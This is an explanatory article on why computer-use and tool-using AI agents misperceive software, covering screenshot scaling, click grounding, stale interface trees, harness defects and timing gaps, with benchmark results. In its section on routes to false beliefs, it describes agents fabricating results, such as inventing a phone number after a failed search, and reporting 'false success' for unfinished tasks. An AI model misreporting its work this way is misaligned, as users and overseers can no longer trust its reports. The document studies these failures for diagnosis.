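# How computer-use and tool-using AI agents misperceive their environment, and how their errors compare with those of driving perception systems

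## What does it mean for a software agent to misperceive its environment?

A computer-use agent is a program in which a large language model, a system that generates text and can often interpret images, operates other software on a person's behalf by clicking and typing in browsers and desktop applications. Tool-using agents are a wider class whose models act by requesting functions, or tools, that search a database, edit a file or run a command. Neither kind has direct access to the software it operates. The model must infer which windows are open, what a file contains and whether the last click had any effect from evidence such as a picture of the screen or a line of text from a tool. An agent misperceives its environment when it treats something false about the software as true. An automated vehicle's driving perception stack (the sensors and software that detect, classify, locate and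 track what surrounds the vehicle) also has to infer a situation from incomplete evidence, which is why the two kinds of error are worth comparing.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a greeting to a friend in a messaging application. The harness, the program that runs the model as an agent, captures the screen and passes the image to the model with the request. The model finds the right conversation and the text field, then replies with structured instructions to click at specific coordinates and type the greeting. The harness carries them out and returns a new screenshot. The model finds the send button, requests another click and receives another screenshot. Once the greeting appears in the conversation, the model tells the user that the message was sent.

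Commercial products follow this pattern closely. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, lists five steps: send the task, inspect the actions the model requests, run them in order, return an updated screen, and repeat until the requests stop. Anthropic's guide for the Claude models, *Computer use tool*, calls the cycle the "agent loop" and stresses that Claude never connects to the machine directly. The developer's application carries out each request and returns the result. The guide's sample code treats a reply with no tool request as completion of the task, so the loop ends there whether or not the greeting has been sent.

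The tool layer, the part of the harness that captures observations, carries out actions and reports results, can fail even when the model works correctly. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from UI-TARS-desktop, an open-source desktop agent, in which a user wanted to send a greeting through WhatsApp. The agent minimised its main window but kept a small transparent status window on top. Typing worked because nothing obstructed the text field. The agent then clicked where the send button appeared in the screenshot, but the operating system delivered the click to the agent's own status window, and the message was never sent. The screenshot did not show which window would receive the click.

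### Environment state and believed state

The environment state is what is true of the software, including its files, records, windows, focus and loading status. The believed state is what the agent takes to be true of it, as its reasoning, actions and reports show. After the failed click in WhatsApp, the greeting was unsent in the environment state. If the agent had then reported that the greeting was on its way, the greeting would have been sent in its believed state.

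Shao and colleagues similarly distinguish environment state from agent state. The environment state covers interface elements, windows, focus, permissions, loading and network conditions. The agent state covers memory, past actions, reasoning and everything in the model's context window (the text and images that the model receives at each step). This agent state is a record that a developer can read. Determining the believed state takes more interpretation, because the model's next sentence may contradict an accurate screenshot in its context window.

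### What each observation channel leaves out

Of the 40 open-source agents that Shao and colleagues examined, 58% relied on screenshots alone, 15% on structured descriptions of the interface alone, and 27% on both. A screenshot records the visible pixels at one moment. It omits whatever is behind another window or further down the page, and it goes out of date as soon as something moves. Shrinking the image also loses detail. Anthropic's sample code shrinks screenshots to at most 1,568 pixels on the long edge and 1.15 million pixels in total. This reduces a 3840 × 2160 display to about 37% of its original width and height, so letters 12 pixels tall become between four and five pixels tall. The model can request a zoom, which returns one region at full resolution. OpenAI recommends sending the original image, up to 10.24 million pixels, which is enough for the same display without shrinking.

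An interface tree replaces the picture with text. Playwright's *Snapshots*, a documentation page for a browser-automation framework, shows a to-do list in which one line reads `checkbox "Toggle Todo" [ref=e10]`. The agent can tick that box by naming e10, without estimating coordinates. But according to Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the tree often has no useful entry for interfaces drawn on a canvas, embedded video, remote desktops, long lists that load only a few rows at a time, or frames from another website. The standard reading of a page also omits elements outside the visible area, stops at a depth of 15 levels and should end at 50,000 characters. References such as e10 expire when the page changes. Playwright's tool returns an error for an expired reference, while Anthropic leaves that check to the developer's code and warns that renumbering a page's elements silently invalidates references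 the model still holds.

An agent receives file contents and command output as exact text, but that text may be incomplete or out of date. Anthropic's reference for Claude Code, its programming agent, describes several such limits. By default, the harness reads back up to 30,000 characters of a command's output. If a successful command produces a long result, the model receives a preview and the path to a file containing the output. If a file changes on disk after the agent reads it, Claude Code still permits an edit when the passage to be replaced matches the current text exactly and appears only once, and it adds a note that the file contains other changes. When an agent delegates work to a subagent, it receives the subagent's final result but not the tool calls or outputs that led to it.

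The tool reply after an action often gives an agent very little evidence of what the action did. In Anthropic's desktop toolset, only screenshots and zooms have to return an image; for a click or a keystroke, the text "OK" is enough. The agent can therefore get the same reply whether it clicked the send button or an empty patch of desktop. Playwright, by contrast, attaches a fresh snapshot after most actions. This is an automatic read-back, an observation made after an action to check that the environment changed as intended. Anthropic says Claude typically ends a group of actions by requesting a screenshot; developers can attach one when it does not.

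Combining the channels helps but still leaves gaps in what the agent can perceive. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software control as "weakly synchronized" because windows change independently of the agent, and a permission prompt can appear after the agent has formed its plan. Even an agent with screenshots, an interface tree, memory and tool replies may miss hidden state or act on delayed or stale information.

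### Why an agent can be wrong without being at fault

Researchers usually describe this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state *s*. The agent takes an action *a*, the environment moves to a new state that depends on *s* and *a*, and the agent receives an observation *o* that carries some information about the new state but may not identify it. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) places database contents and user preferences in *s*, and tool output and the user's words in *o*. In this account, language-model agents never observe *s* directly.

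The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that issues a command to turn off the lights. With 90% probability the lights go off, and with 10% probability a network delay or system error leaves them on. Suppose the tool replies "OK" in both cases. The probability that the lights are off is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, the same as before the reply. Even an agent that reasoned perfectly would guess that the lights are off and be wrong one time in ten. If the tool instead returned an error in 80% of the failures, an "OK" would raise the probability to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.02), or about 98%. This improvement comes entirely from the more informative reply, since the agent's reasoning is unchanged.

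In the textbook treatment, the agent tracks this uncertainty with a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything it has observed. Current agents seldom do this explicitly. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, notes that these agents act directly on their history of observations and actions. *Belief Memory* (2026) makes a related criticism of agent memory systems, which it says discard uncertainty by storing conclusions from noisy evidence as though they were settled. If an agent can be only 90% sure that the lights are off but writes "lights off" in its notes, it will treat this as certain in every later step, when it could have recorded the 10% chance of error.

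### Judging an agent by what it could have known

Jin and colleagues build this distinction into their definition of hallucination. They take as given everything the agent has to go on, which is the task, the current screen and the history so far. An action *a* then counts as a hallucination if it meets two conditions. The agent must have assigned *a* a higher probability than the best available action *a\**, and the expected value of *a* must fall short of that of *a\** by more than a tolerance δ:

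Q(*a\**) − Q(*a*) > δ

Q is the expected return from taking an action and then following the best policy available to an agent with the same information. The tolerance keeps harmless variations, such as a slightly longer route through a menu, from counting as errors.

The definition compares the agent with a careful person who sees the same observations, not with an "oracle" that can consult hidden page structure or a replay of what happened later. An oracle does better whenever two environment states produce the same observation but call for different actions, which is called perceptual aliasing. In the WhatsApp case, the same screenshot could come from a state in which clicking the button sends the greeting or from one in which an overlay blocks the click. No policy that sees only that screenshot can act correctly in both states, so the click itself is not a hallucination. The next screenshot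 may well distinguish them, because an unsent greeting would normally still be in the text field. An agent that saw the unsent greeting and still reported success would fail the test, since a careful person would have noticed it.

Nobody can compute the best policy for real software, so Jin and colleagues use human experts with the same information as a substitute. This makes the criterion less precise than its formula. The researchers labelled the initial test cases themselves and revised some labels after reading the reasoning of the AI models they were evaluating as judges. One of those models, Seed-1.8, matched the detailed labels in 73.6% of one annotator's cases and 52.5% of another's. The annotators worked on different cases, so some of that gap may come from differences in difficulty rather than inconsistent labelling.

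Lin and colleagues instead say that a perception hallucination occurs when the agent's internal observation deviates significantly from the actual environment, and they include a distorted camera lens among the possible causes. Under the standard that Jin and colleagues apply, an agent would not be at fault if its faulty camera left no clue that anything was wrong. This stricter notion of fault is more useful for deciding what to repair, because training the model can reduce errors that a careful observer would have avoided, whereas perceptual aliasing calls for a better observation.

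### Four routes to a false believed state

An agent's false beliefs can come from four kinds of failure, which differ in what information reached the agent and what the agent did with it. A criterion for deciding whether the agent is at fault does not identify which failure produced the belief.

| Failure | What reached the agent | Example from the messaging task |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading a true observation | Accurate evidence | The screen shows a chat with Anna Berg, and the agent takes it for the chat with Anna Bell |
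| Receiving a false or stale observation | Evidence that does not match the software | The tool layer returns a screenshot from before the user switched to another chat |
| Reporting a result never received | No usable result | A contact search returns an error, and the agent supplies a phone number anyway |
| Assuming that an action worked | Too little evidence of the outcome, or evidence that the agent did not check | The click returns "OK", and the agent reports a sent message while the text remains in the field |

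The phone number in the third row is a fabricated result, a value that the agent reports although no tool returned it in usable form. The report in the fourth row is a false success, which means the agent says it completed the task but the state of the environment shows it did not. It follows an unsignalled failure, in which the tool or page reports success or reports nothing, so the agent has to infer the problem. These failures can occur in sequence. For example, a stale screenshot may lead the agent to click the wrong place, and the agent may then assume that the click worked.

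These errors also differ in how far the agent is to blame. A careful person would usually avoid misreading a legible screen and would not invent a phone number, but could be misled by a stale screenshot that showed no sign of its age. An agent that assumes success after a bare "OK" is partly to blame, because it could have requested another look before reporting.

Bad planning is different from misperception. An agent can read every name on the screen correctly and still send the greeting to a family group because it misjudged what the user wanted. Jin and colleagues give an example in which the agent UI-TARS-1.5 was explicitly told to click the first slide of a presentation but tried to open a settings panel. They classify this as a reasoning error, a separate category from perception errors.

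A missed click after a correct reading is harder to classify. It is a failure of grounding, the step that links an intended target, such as the send button, to the right element or coordinates. Sometimes the fault is in how the tool layer scales coordinates. If the real display has twice as many pixels in each direction as the screenshot, and the harness does not convert the coordinates, a click requested at (500, 300) lands at the point that is (250, 150) in the screenshot. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice gives a scaling fault as the likely cause of clicks with a consistent offset, and ambiguous instructions or similar-looking neighbours as the likely cause of clicks on the wrong element entirely. Jin and colleagues nevertheless count one near miss as a perception error: the agent GUI-Owl intended to press a "Continue listening" button but produced coordinates in an inactive area. Their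 classification makes sense if perception includes locating a target as well as recognising it. What the agent does next matters more for its believed state. If it notices the miss, it can click again with its picture of the software still accurate, but if it carries on as if the button had responded, it now holds a false belief as well.

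## How do agents misread screens and interface elements?

To press a send button, an agent has to recognise the button, judge whether it is ready to use and produce coordinates that fall inside it. An error at any of these steps can make the click fail, even when the screenshot is accurate and current. The remedy depends on the error, since a sharper image helps with a blurred icon but does little for an agent that expects a button where none exists.

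### From a screenshot to a pair of coordinates

Agents that work from screenshots rely on a vision-language model, which accepts images and text. The model typically divides the screenshot into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that summarises its contents. It processes these numbers together with the instruction and generates an answer piece by piece, so it predicts the digits of a click at (412, 230) much as it predicts the next word of a sentence. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) point out in *GUI-Perturbed* that standard fine-tuning rewards the right digits but gives the model no direct signal about how elements are arranged in space. A model can therefore learn to produce plausible coordinates without forming a better representation of the layout.

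Shrinking a screenshot magnifies the model's click errors. If the harness shrinks a screen from 3840 pixels wide to 1280, a toolbar icon 16 pixels wide becomes about 5 pixels wide. If the model then places its click 3 pixels to the right of the icon's centre in the smaller image, the harness multiplies the coordinates by three and clicks 9 pixels from the centre on the real screen. The icon's edge is only 8 pixels from its centre, so the click misses. With the same 3-pixel error on a full-size image, the click would have hit the icon. If another icon begins 4 pixels beyond the first, a 5-pixel error in the smaller image becomes 15 pixels on the real screen, and the click activates the neighbouring icon. These examples assume that the code converts the coordinates correctly, which it does not always do.

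Shrinking a screenshot can also hide a control's state. A tick's two-pixel stroke becomes less than a pixel wide and blends into the box, so ticked and unticked boxes may look alike. Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, found grounding models highly sensitive to low resolution on mobile, desktop and web interfaces.

Having models inspect the screen more closely recovers some of the loss. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) introduces a method that has a model inspect relevant regions of the screen instead of answering from a single view. Its main test is ScreenSpot-Pro, which, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026), contains 1,581 samples from 23 professional applications. With the open model Qwen3-VL, closer inspection raised overall accuracy by 13.9 percentage points to 68.7%. Accuracy on icons rose from 14.1%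 to 40.6% in computer-aided design (CAD) software and from 35.8% to 67.9% in office software. Much of the information was evidently in the original pixels, but the model failed to use it when it looked only once. Closer inspection also narrows the area the model has to search, so the gain does not come from recovered detail alone.

### Near misses and wrong targets

Grounding tests usually count a click as correct if it falls inside a box drawn around the target. *Bel* (2026), a paper on improving visual agents without further training, applies this rule strictly, so a click that misses the right button by one pixel scores the same as a click on the wrong button.

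Wang and colleagues examined failures by hand to separate clicks that missed the right element from cases where the model chose the wrong one. Sometimes the model identified the right element but clicked the wrong area, or named the right element in its reasoning and then gave unrelated coordinates. In other cases it chose the wrong element, as when one model clicked the label "First Name" instead of the input field below it. The researchers also warn that a model can confuse the formula bar in Google Sheets with the browser's search bar, because both are white rectangles near the top of the screen. More precise coordinates would not prevent these errors, because the model has chosen the wrong target.

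An agent can find the right control and still click the wrong part of it. In *FineState-Bench*, Ji, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 2,209 static screenshots from desktop, web and mobile software and asked them to set a control to an exact state. In one example, the agent has to move a volume slider from 45.2% to 77.7%, and the region that produces this setting spans about 2% of the screen's width. The researchers drew one box around each control and another around the part the agent has to operate. Agents gave one point to locate the control and another to operate it.

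UGround-7B, the strongest of the eight models in the main comparison, located the control in 53.0% of cases but hit its working part in 22.8%. On sliders, it located the control 82.1% of the time but never hit the working part. On steppers, which have plus and minus buttons, it located the control 96.7% of the time and hit the working part 80.0% of the time. Continuous controls such as sliders are harder because clicking on most of their visible area sets the wrong value.

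Ji and colleagues then tested whether the agents failed to understand the control or only failed to locate it. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, a written description of the target, a box around the place to operate, or both. The description alone changed its success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points on any platform. The box alone raised it from 17.6% to 26.1% on mobile, from 11.8% to 24.7% on the web and from 0.7% to 13.1% on desktop. The model had produced these boxes in a separate step, so it could often find the right place when it had no other task.

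These figures are better evidence about locating controls than about setting them. The screenshots are static, so the exact-state score depends on recorded or annotated states. When two annotators independently marked 200 cases, their boxes for the working part had a median overlap of 68.0%, against 83.5% for the whole control. Every model scored zero at both locating and operating seven types of control, including date pickers and dropdown lists. Gemini 2.5 Flash located tabs 93.3% of the time, so a fault in the annotations or scoring seems at least as likely as a complete inability to find dropdown lists. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old by late-2026 standards.

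### Errors about what the screen shows

An agent can also click accurately and still be wrong about what is on the screen. Jin and colleagues sorted the perception failures of screen-operating agents into four types: errors about the screen as a whole, an element's existence, its attributes, and its relation to other things.

Screenshot-state errors are mistakes about the condition of the whole screen. One agent began acting while the page was still loading, and another tried to type into a field it had not activated. In a third case, the screen showed that three digits of a PIN had already been entered. The next digit was 7, but the agent concluded it still had to enter the third digit, 3.

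An agent makes an existence error when it invents an interface element. When asked to return to the previous screen, the open model Qwen2.5-VL tried to click a back arrow in the bottom-left corner, which was empty. Jin and colleagues attribute this to expectations about how interfaces usually look. The agent could have used the phone's own back command, which was one of its permitted actions.

Attribute errors are mistakes about what an element looks like, what it does or how to operate it. In one photo-editing task, the agent had to drag a slider to adjust the tint, but it clicked the most prominent button instead. The researchers also count failing to notice a visible target as an attribute error. They argue that the agent usually comes across the element but misjudges what it is, and so fails to match it to the instruction.

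Relation errors happen when an agent misjudges how elements are positioned or connected. For example, an agent selecting a time slot in a timetable has to match the row for 8pm with the column for Sunday, May 5th. It can read both headings correctly and still choose the wrong cell. GUI-Owl's near miss on the "Continue listening" button is also a relation error.

These types of error are not always easy to tell apart. A loading spinner and a pause button both show the screen's current state, but only the button changes it. Jin and colleagues therefore classify a misread spinner as an error about the screenshot state and a misread pause button as an attribute error. In another case, an agent said it would click a map's "Layers" button but clicked another part of the map. It might have misidentified the button, misjudged its location or produced an action that did not match its reasoning, so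 the annotators accepted all three labels.

Misreading a screen can spoil a long task. *EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,756 information-retrieval tasks in six business applications. In one task in EspoCRM, a customer-records system, the page showed everything the agent needed to answer after its fifth action, but the agent misperceived the page and kept going. It then overlooked the key information on the final page too and gave a wrong answer. In iTOP, a system for managing IT services, an agent mistook one type of interface element for another, and its later actions departed from the intended workflow. Agents in this environment select an element by its ID and leave the coordinates to the tool layer, so more accurate coordinates would not have prevented the mistake.

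Mo and colleagues also varied what the agents could see. Qwen2.5-VL-32B completed 10.7% of tasks with screenshots alone, 27.2% with an accessibility tree alone, and 22.3% with both. A version they had trained on business software completed 15.6%, 35.2% and 53.7% in the same three conditions. Adding screenshots to an accessibility tree can therefore hurt an agent that has not learned to combine the two, although these success rates also depend on planning and knowledge of the applications.

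### What happens when the interface changes

A model may locate a button by interpreting the page or by relying on where similar buttons usually appear. Testing it once on each screenshot cannot distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues therefore took 390 steps from recorded web tasks and displayed each page in four versions: the original, one with altered styling and button order, one at 70% zoom and one with smaller text. They also wrote two instructions for each target, a direct one that named it ("Click on 'Submit' button") and a relational one that described its position ("Click on the button above 'Email'").

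The three models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GTA1-7B, share the same base and differ in later training. On the original pages, they followed 87% to 93% of direct instructions correctly. With relational instructions, accuracy fell to 65.8% for GTA1, 45.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and 35.0% for UI-TARS. UI-TARS scores 89.7% on ScreenSpot-V2, a more general grounding test with 1,272 instructions, so a model can score well on that test and still often misjudge above, below, left and right. When UI-TARS reasoned in writing before answering, the gap between its accuracy on direct and relational instructions narrowed from 63.3 to 48.7 percentage points. The same change made GTA1 less accurate on both kinds of instruction.

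Zooming out to 70% reduced accuracy by 3.3 to 7.9 percentage points, depending on the model and type of instruction, though the smallest drop was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues saw models click where the target had been at the original scale, which supports their view that the models had partly memorised positions. But zooming out also shrinks every element, so some of the loss may come from missing detail. Reducing only the text size had no significant effect in any of the 12 comparisons.

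Across the 12 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning mode, the altered styling changed the outcome of 698 out of 4,680 predictions. Average accuracy was almost unchanged because 378 predictions went from right to wrong and 320 went from wrong to right. A click that used to work could therefore fail after a website is redesigned, even if the model's overall score stays about the same.

### Measured hallucination rates and the effect of training

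Deciding whether an agent misread a screen takes more judgement than counting missed clicks. Jin and colleagues used other vision-language models as judges, after testing seven candidates. Each candidate saw an agent's response and had to choose among the four perception errors, four reasoning errors and a ninth category for no serious error. An answer counted as correct if it matched any of up to three labels that the researchers had assigned. They chose Gemini 3 Flash, which was right in 81.4% of cases, Seed-1.8 (68.8%) and Qwen3-VL Plus (60.0%) for the panel.

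The panel then had the easier task of deciding whether a response contained any hallucination. On this yes-or-no question, the three judges had agreed with the researchers in 89.8%, 78.7% and 76.0% of the qualifying cases. The researchers chose the requests for this task because agents often fail on them, so the resulting hallucination rates are higher than a user would see in ordinary work. The rates include both reasoning and perception errors.

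The researchers next trained three agents on 9,000 samples. The agents learned from 3,000 written examples of how to describe the screen, relate it to the task, choose an action and check that the action matches the reasoning. On the other 6,000, they practised by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards for following this format and choosing the correct action. Hallucination rates fell and grounding scores rose for all three.

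| Model | Hallucination rate, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | ScreenSpot-V2 accuracy | ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.5% → 25.0% | 77.2% → 86.6% | 22.6% → 31.3% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 54.5% → 21.3% | 81.9% → 88.7% | 38.5% → 43.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.3% → 21.7% | 86.6% → 88.4% | 43.8% → 48.8% |

Hallucinations fell after training according to all three judge models, but Seed-1.8 put GUI-Owl's rate before training at 39.0% and Gemini 3 Flash put it at 54.5%, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size. Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, made more perception errors than UI-TARS, especially about relations. UI-TARS, which specialises in operating interfaces, more often ignored the instruction for the current step.

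Models that were judged to hallucinate less did not always locate interface elements more accurately. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL only to imitate ordinary examples, without the structured reasoning or reinforcement learning, its hallucination rate fell from 57.5% to 39.2%, but its ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy also fell, from 22.6% to 17.3%. UI-TARS showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues also saw accuracy fall, both on their own test and on ScreenSpot-V2, when they fine-tuned UI-TARS on as many as 25,000 examples, including altered web pages. They adjusted only a very small part of the model, so training more of it might have worked better.

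Rewarding correct clicks looks more promising than imitation. Jin and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on ScreenSpot-Pro to 31.3% by adding reinforcement learning. GTA1, built from UI-TARS with a reward for accurate clicks, handled relational instructions far better than UI-TARS did, but it also learned from different data, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

### What late-2026 grounding scores leave open

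Frontier models now do much better than the small models in these studies. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 launch announcement, OpenAI reports that the new model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro without tools. It lists 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Cropping can also raise a model's score. *MHVF* (2026), a paper on searching among several candidate locations, lists a published result of 87.9% for GPT-5.5 when the model examined successively smaller parts of the screen.

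Smaller open models still often mislocate interface elements in professional software. *BiGrounder* (2026), which trains models both to locate elements and to write instructions for them, reports that its version of Qwen3.5-9B scored 92.0% on ScreenSpot-V2 but 65.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, the professional software benchmark. *GroundingPI* (2026) reports an overall ScreenSpot-Pro score of 65.8% for its own model and warns that near-perfect results on ScreenSpot-V2 do not mean interface grounding is solved. The model's gains over Qwen3-VL-4B were uneven. It scored 56.3% on CAD icons, compared with 26.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B, but both scored 57.9% on CAD text.

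At 92.7% accuracy, a model still misses about 115 of the 1,581 targets. If a task required 20 clicks of this difficulty and the agent couldn't correct misses, it would land all 20 only 22% of the time, assuming each click's outcome is independent. Real tasks usually include many larger, easier targets, and an agent that notices a miss can try again. A static test doesn't measure that mix of targets or the agent's ability to recover.

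Results on live tasks do not follow grounding scores closely. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, accuracy on the grounding test ScreenSpot-Pro rose by 15.8 percentage points. The score on OSWorld 2.0, where agents carry out whole computer tasks and can earn partial credit, rose by 6.9 points, from 65.7% to 72.6%. The tests use different scales and software, so the difference in gains does not show how many of the remaining failures involve perception.

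A grounding test also leaves out much of what an agent has to perceive in practice. The instruction identifies the target, so the agent does not have to work out which button the task requires or whether the page has finished loading. The evaluation script *Bel* uses checks only the coordinates, not the action name, so an answer that points to the right slider passes even if the slider needs dragging. The scoring can also be too strict. Jin and colleagues describe list items in which the text and the icon beside it open the same page, but the reference answer accepts only a click on the text.

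The test also doesn't cover what happens after the click. A click in the centre of a greyed-out "Submit" button can count as correct, although on a live page it would submit nothing. The agent would have to notice from the next screenshot that the form was still there.

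## When does the software around the model supply a false picture?

A new screenshot corrects a mistake only if it shows the software accurately. The tool layer captures that screenshot, gives the model the display size, delivers its clicks and returns the results. A fault in any of these steps can make a model act wrongly even when its reasoning is sound, much as a faulty sensor can mislead a well-designed vehicle. In the WhatsApp case, where the agent's own status window received the click, a more accurate vision model would have clicked in the same place.

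### 335 failures in 40 open-source agents

The broadest evidence on such faults comes from Shao and colleagues, who searched GitHub for programs in which a language model operates a browser, desktop or phone. They chose 40 of about 500 repositories, each with a working agent loop, real tools for observing and acting, and enough code and bug reports to study. Sixteen worked on the web, 17 on desktops and 7 on phones. They examined the latest versions as of 1 January 2026, when 63% of the projects were less than a year old.

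The 40 projects had about 2,000 bug reports. Filtering and manual review left 208 candidates, half closed and half still open. For the closed reports, the researchers relied on the developers' discussions and fixes. They turned the open ones into 62 tasks, each with a starting state, an instruction and a test of success, and ran every task 20 times. In this way they confirmed 99 defects. They then looked for each defect in the other 39 applications and counted each reproducible case as a separate failure, which brought the total to 335.

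About 70% of the failures therefore come from a search for mistakes the researchers already knew, and patterns that are easy to recognise in source code may be overrepresented. The total counts places where the software can fail and doesn't measure how often an agent fails in use. A defect that ruins every task counts the same as one that only an unusual screen triggers. Closed commercial agents may have checks that these mostly young projects lack, or they may have different faults.

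### Eleven defect patterns

Shao and colleagues sorted the failures into 11 patterns, according to where in the agent loop the first error occurred.

| Phase | Defect pattern | What goes wrong | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing the screen (88 failures) | Observation hallucination | The software accepts a nonexistent element or an unfinished task as real | 33% |
| | Target grounding error | The code links the target to the wrong element or coordinates, or rejects a valid one | 38% |
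| | State exposure gap | The observation omits something that affects the next action | 18% |
| Planning the next step (104) | Progress check failure | The loop keeps repeating an action that changes nothing | 65% |
| | Escalation boundary failure | The software treats a CAPTCHA or similar barrier as an ordinary page | 5% |
| | Context budget overflow | Tool output exceeds what the model can accept | 48% |
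| Carrying out the action (82) | Tool schema mismatch | The code cannot interpret the form of the model's request | 63% |
| | Parameter semantics error | The code changes what the request means | 25% |
| | Missing execution preconditions | The tool acts before the window, field or machine is ready | 33% |
| Returning feedback (61) | Temporal feedback mismatch | The tool reports a result before the screen has settled | 20% |
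| | Lifecycle propagation failure | The agent gets no usable error when a window closes or a machine shuts down | 58% |

Many of these defects don't give the agent a false picture. For example, one agent's parser crashes when the model writes coordinates without a comma. The observation and feedback phases, which are the most relevant here, account for 149 of the 335 failures (44%). Few of these involve hidden state or bad timing. The study's averages per application imply about 14 state exposure gaps and 11 temporal feedback mismatches, compared with about 80 progress check failures.

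About 290 of the failures (86.6%) involved incorrect behaviour. In 119 cases the agent did the wrong thing without any crash or other stop signal, so someone would have had to notice the wrong result.

### Observations that omit or distort the screen

In the WhatsApp case, the screenshot did not show which window was on top, but the operating system had that information, since it sent the click to the topmost window. The tool could have checked this before clicking, and refused to click if the top window was the agent's own.

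Clevrr-Computer, another desktop agent, has a tool that always gives the vision model a display size of 1920 × 1080 pixels, whatever the real size. This causes the same kind of scaling error as unconverted coordinates. On a display 2560 pixels wide, a click meant for horizontal pixel 1920 would land at pixel 1440, even if the model had judged the button's relative position correctly.

The web agent SeeAct had to find a table column named "topics", which could be reached only by scrolling sideways. Its observation covered only the visible part of the table. The model repeatedly concluded that nothing on the page matched, then gave up. That conclusion was true of the visible columns, but a careful person might have tried scrolling, so the agent may be partly at fault if a scroll bar was visible.

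Taking a screenshot can change the screen. In the agent computer_use_ootb, the screenshot tool closed a dropdown list called "Numbers Covered" before the agent could choose an option. The model saw a closed list and reopened it, and the next screenshot closed it again. Each click made sense given the latest image. The loop continued because no code checked whether the list was still open or whether the agent was repeating itself.

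### Interface trees that disagree with the screen

An interface tree can mislead an agent even when every entry in it is accurate. *A11y-Compressor* (2026), a paper on shortening these trees, notes that they list the elements of a dialog alongside the elements behind it. An agent may then choose a background button that the dialog blocks. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes the same risk when a page snapshot does not record that one element covers another.

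Trees also go out of date. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 225 elements from 38 live websites where the text in the page structure disagreed with the text on screen. Some were tickers, clocks and counters whose recorded values became outdated within seconds, before the screenshot was taken.

The researchers then tested which source models would follow when the screenshot and the tree disagreed. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and several small open ones, read 85% to 93% of the test values correctly from web screenshots alone. When the researchers added a tree with a different value, the models gave the tree's value in 30% to 75% of the cases they had read correctly. On unaltered pages with stale trees, models gave the outdated value in up to 88% of cases. The tool layer supplied a false value alongside a true one, but the error is also partly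 the model's, because it used the false value without detecting the conflict.

### A false record of the agent's own work

The same problem arises in agents that never look at a screen. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had edited several files in a Java project when its harness condensed the long conversation into a summary. The summary left out the edits, although they were still in the files. The agent then made a new plan and waited for the user, as if it had just started.

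*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 255 bugs from Codex, Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI, including some in which the harness, the software around the model, gave the model a false picture. Each bug depended on both a particular model response and how the harness handled it. In 108 of them, the result was wrong but no error or warning appeared. Not all of these 108 involved false observations, since in some the model ignored instructions or invented its own results.

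### How the screen changes while the agent thinks

Even a complete and accurate screenshot can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. The harness captures the screen, the model takes several seconds to choose an action, and the harness then clicks on whatever is now at the chosen position. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed the gap between screenshot and action on 10 desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Other models and harnesses will have different delays, but a page can display a new window in far less than a second.

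On the Forbes homepage, an advertisement can appear after the rest of the page has loaded. An agent may capture the page, decide to click on an article, and hit the advertisement that has since covered it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, use this example to define the problem. Let *s*<sub>c</sub> be the state of the page when the agent captures it and *s*<sub>u</sub> its state when the agent acts. The action *a* goes wrong when its target differs between the two:

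Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>c</sub>) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>u</sub>)

Bind is the element or value that the action refers to in a given state. For the click on the Forbes page, Bind changes from the article to the advertisement, although the coordinates stay the same.

An agent that names a page element instead of giving coordinates can often avoid this error. If the element is still there, the agent activates the right one, and if it has gone, the action usually fails visibly. Naming the element does not help when it remains on the page but its meaning changes. In one test, the agent is allowed to buy a ticket only if it costs $600 or less. The price is $500 when the agent looks and $700 when it clicks "Buy". All 10 open-source agents that Jiang and colleagues tested failed on at least one kind of page change. The researchers scheduled many of those changes to fall between the agent's look and its action,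 so the result shows that the agents are vulnerable but does not measure how often they would fail on ordinary pages.

### Separating old information from slow or bad decisions

An agent may miss a moving target because its model chose badly, answered too late, or used an old position. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) separated these explanations with a task in which an agent must click on a moving balloon. The agent always succeeded when the balloon paused until the model answered, and also when the images kept changing but a click on the original position still counted. When the balloon really moved, at 8 pixels per second, the agent missed every time, even though its clicks arrived before the deadline.

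The researchers then took the coordinates from the latest screenshot instead of the first, and kept the timing of the click the same. The success rate rose from 0% to 100%. The model had chosen the right object, and only the coordinates were out of date.

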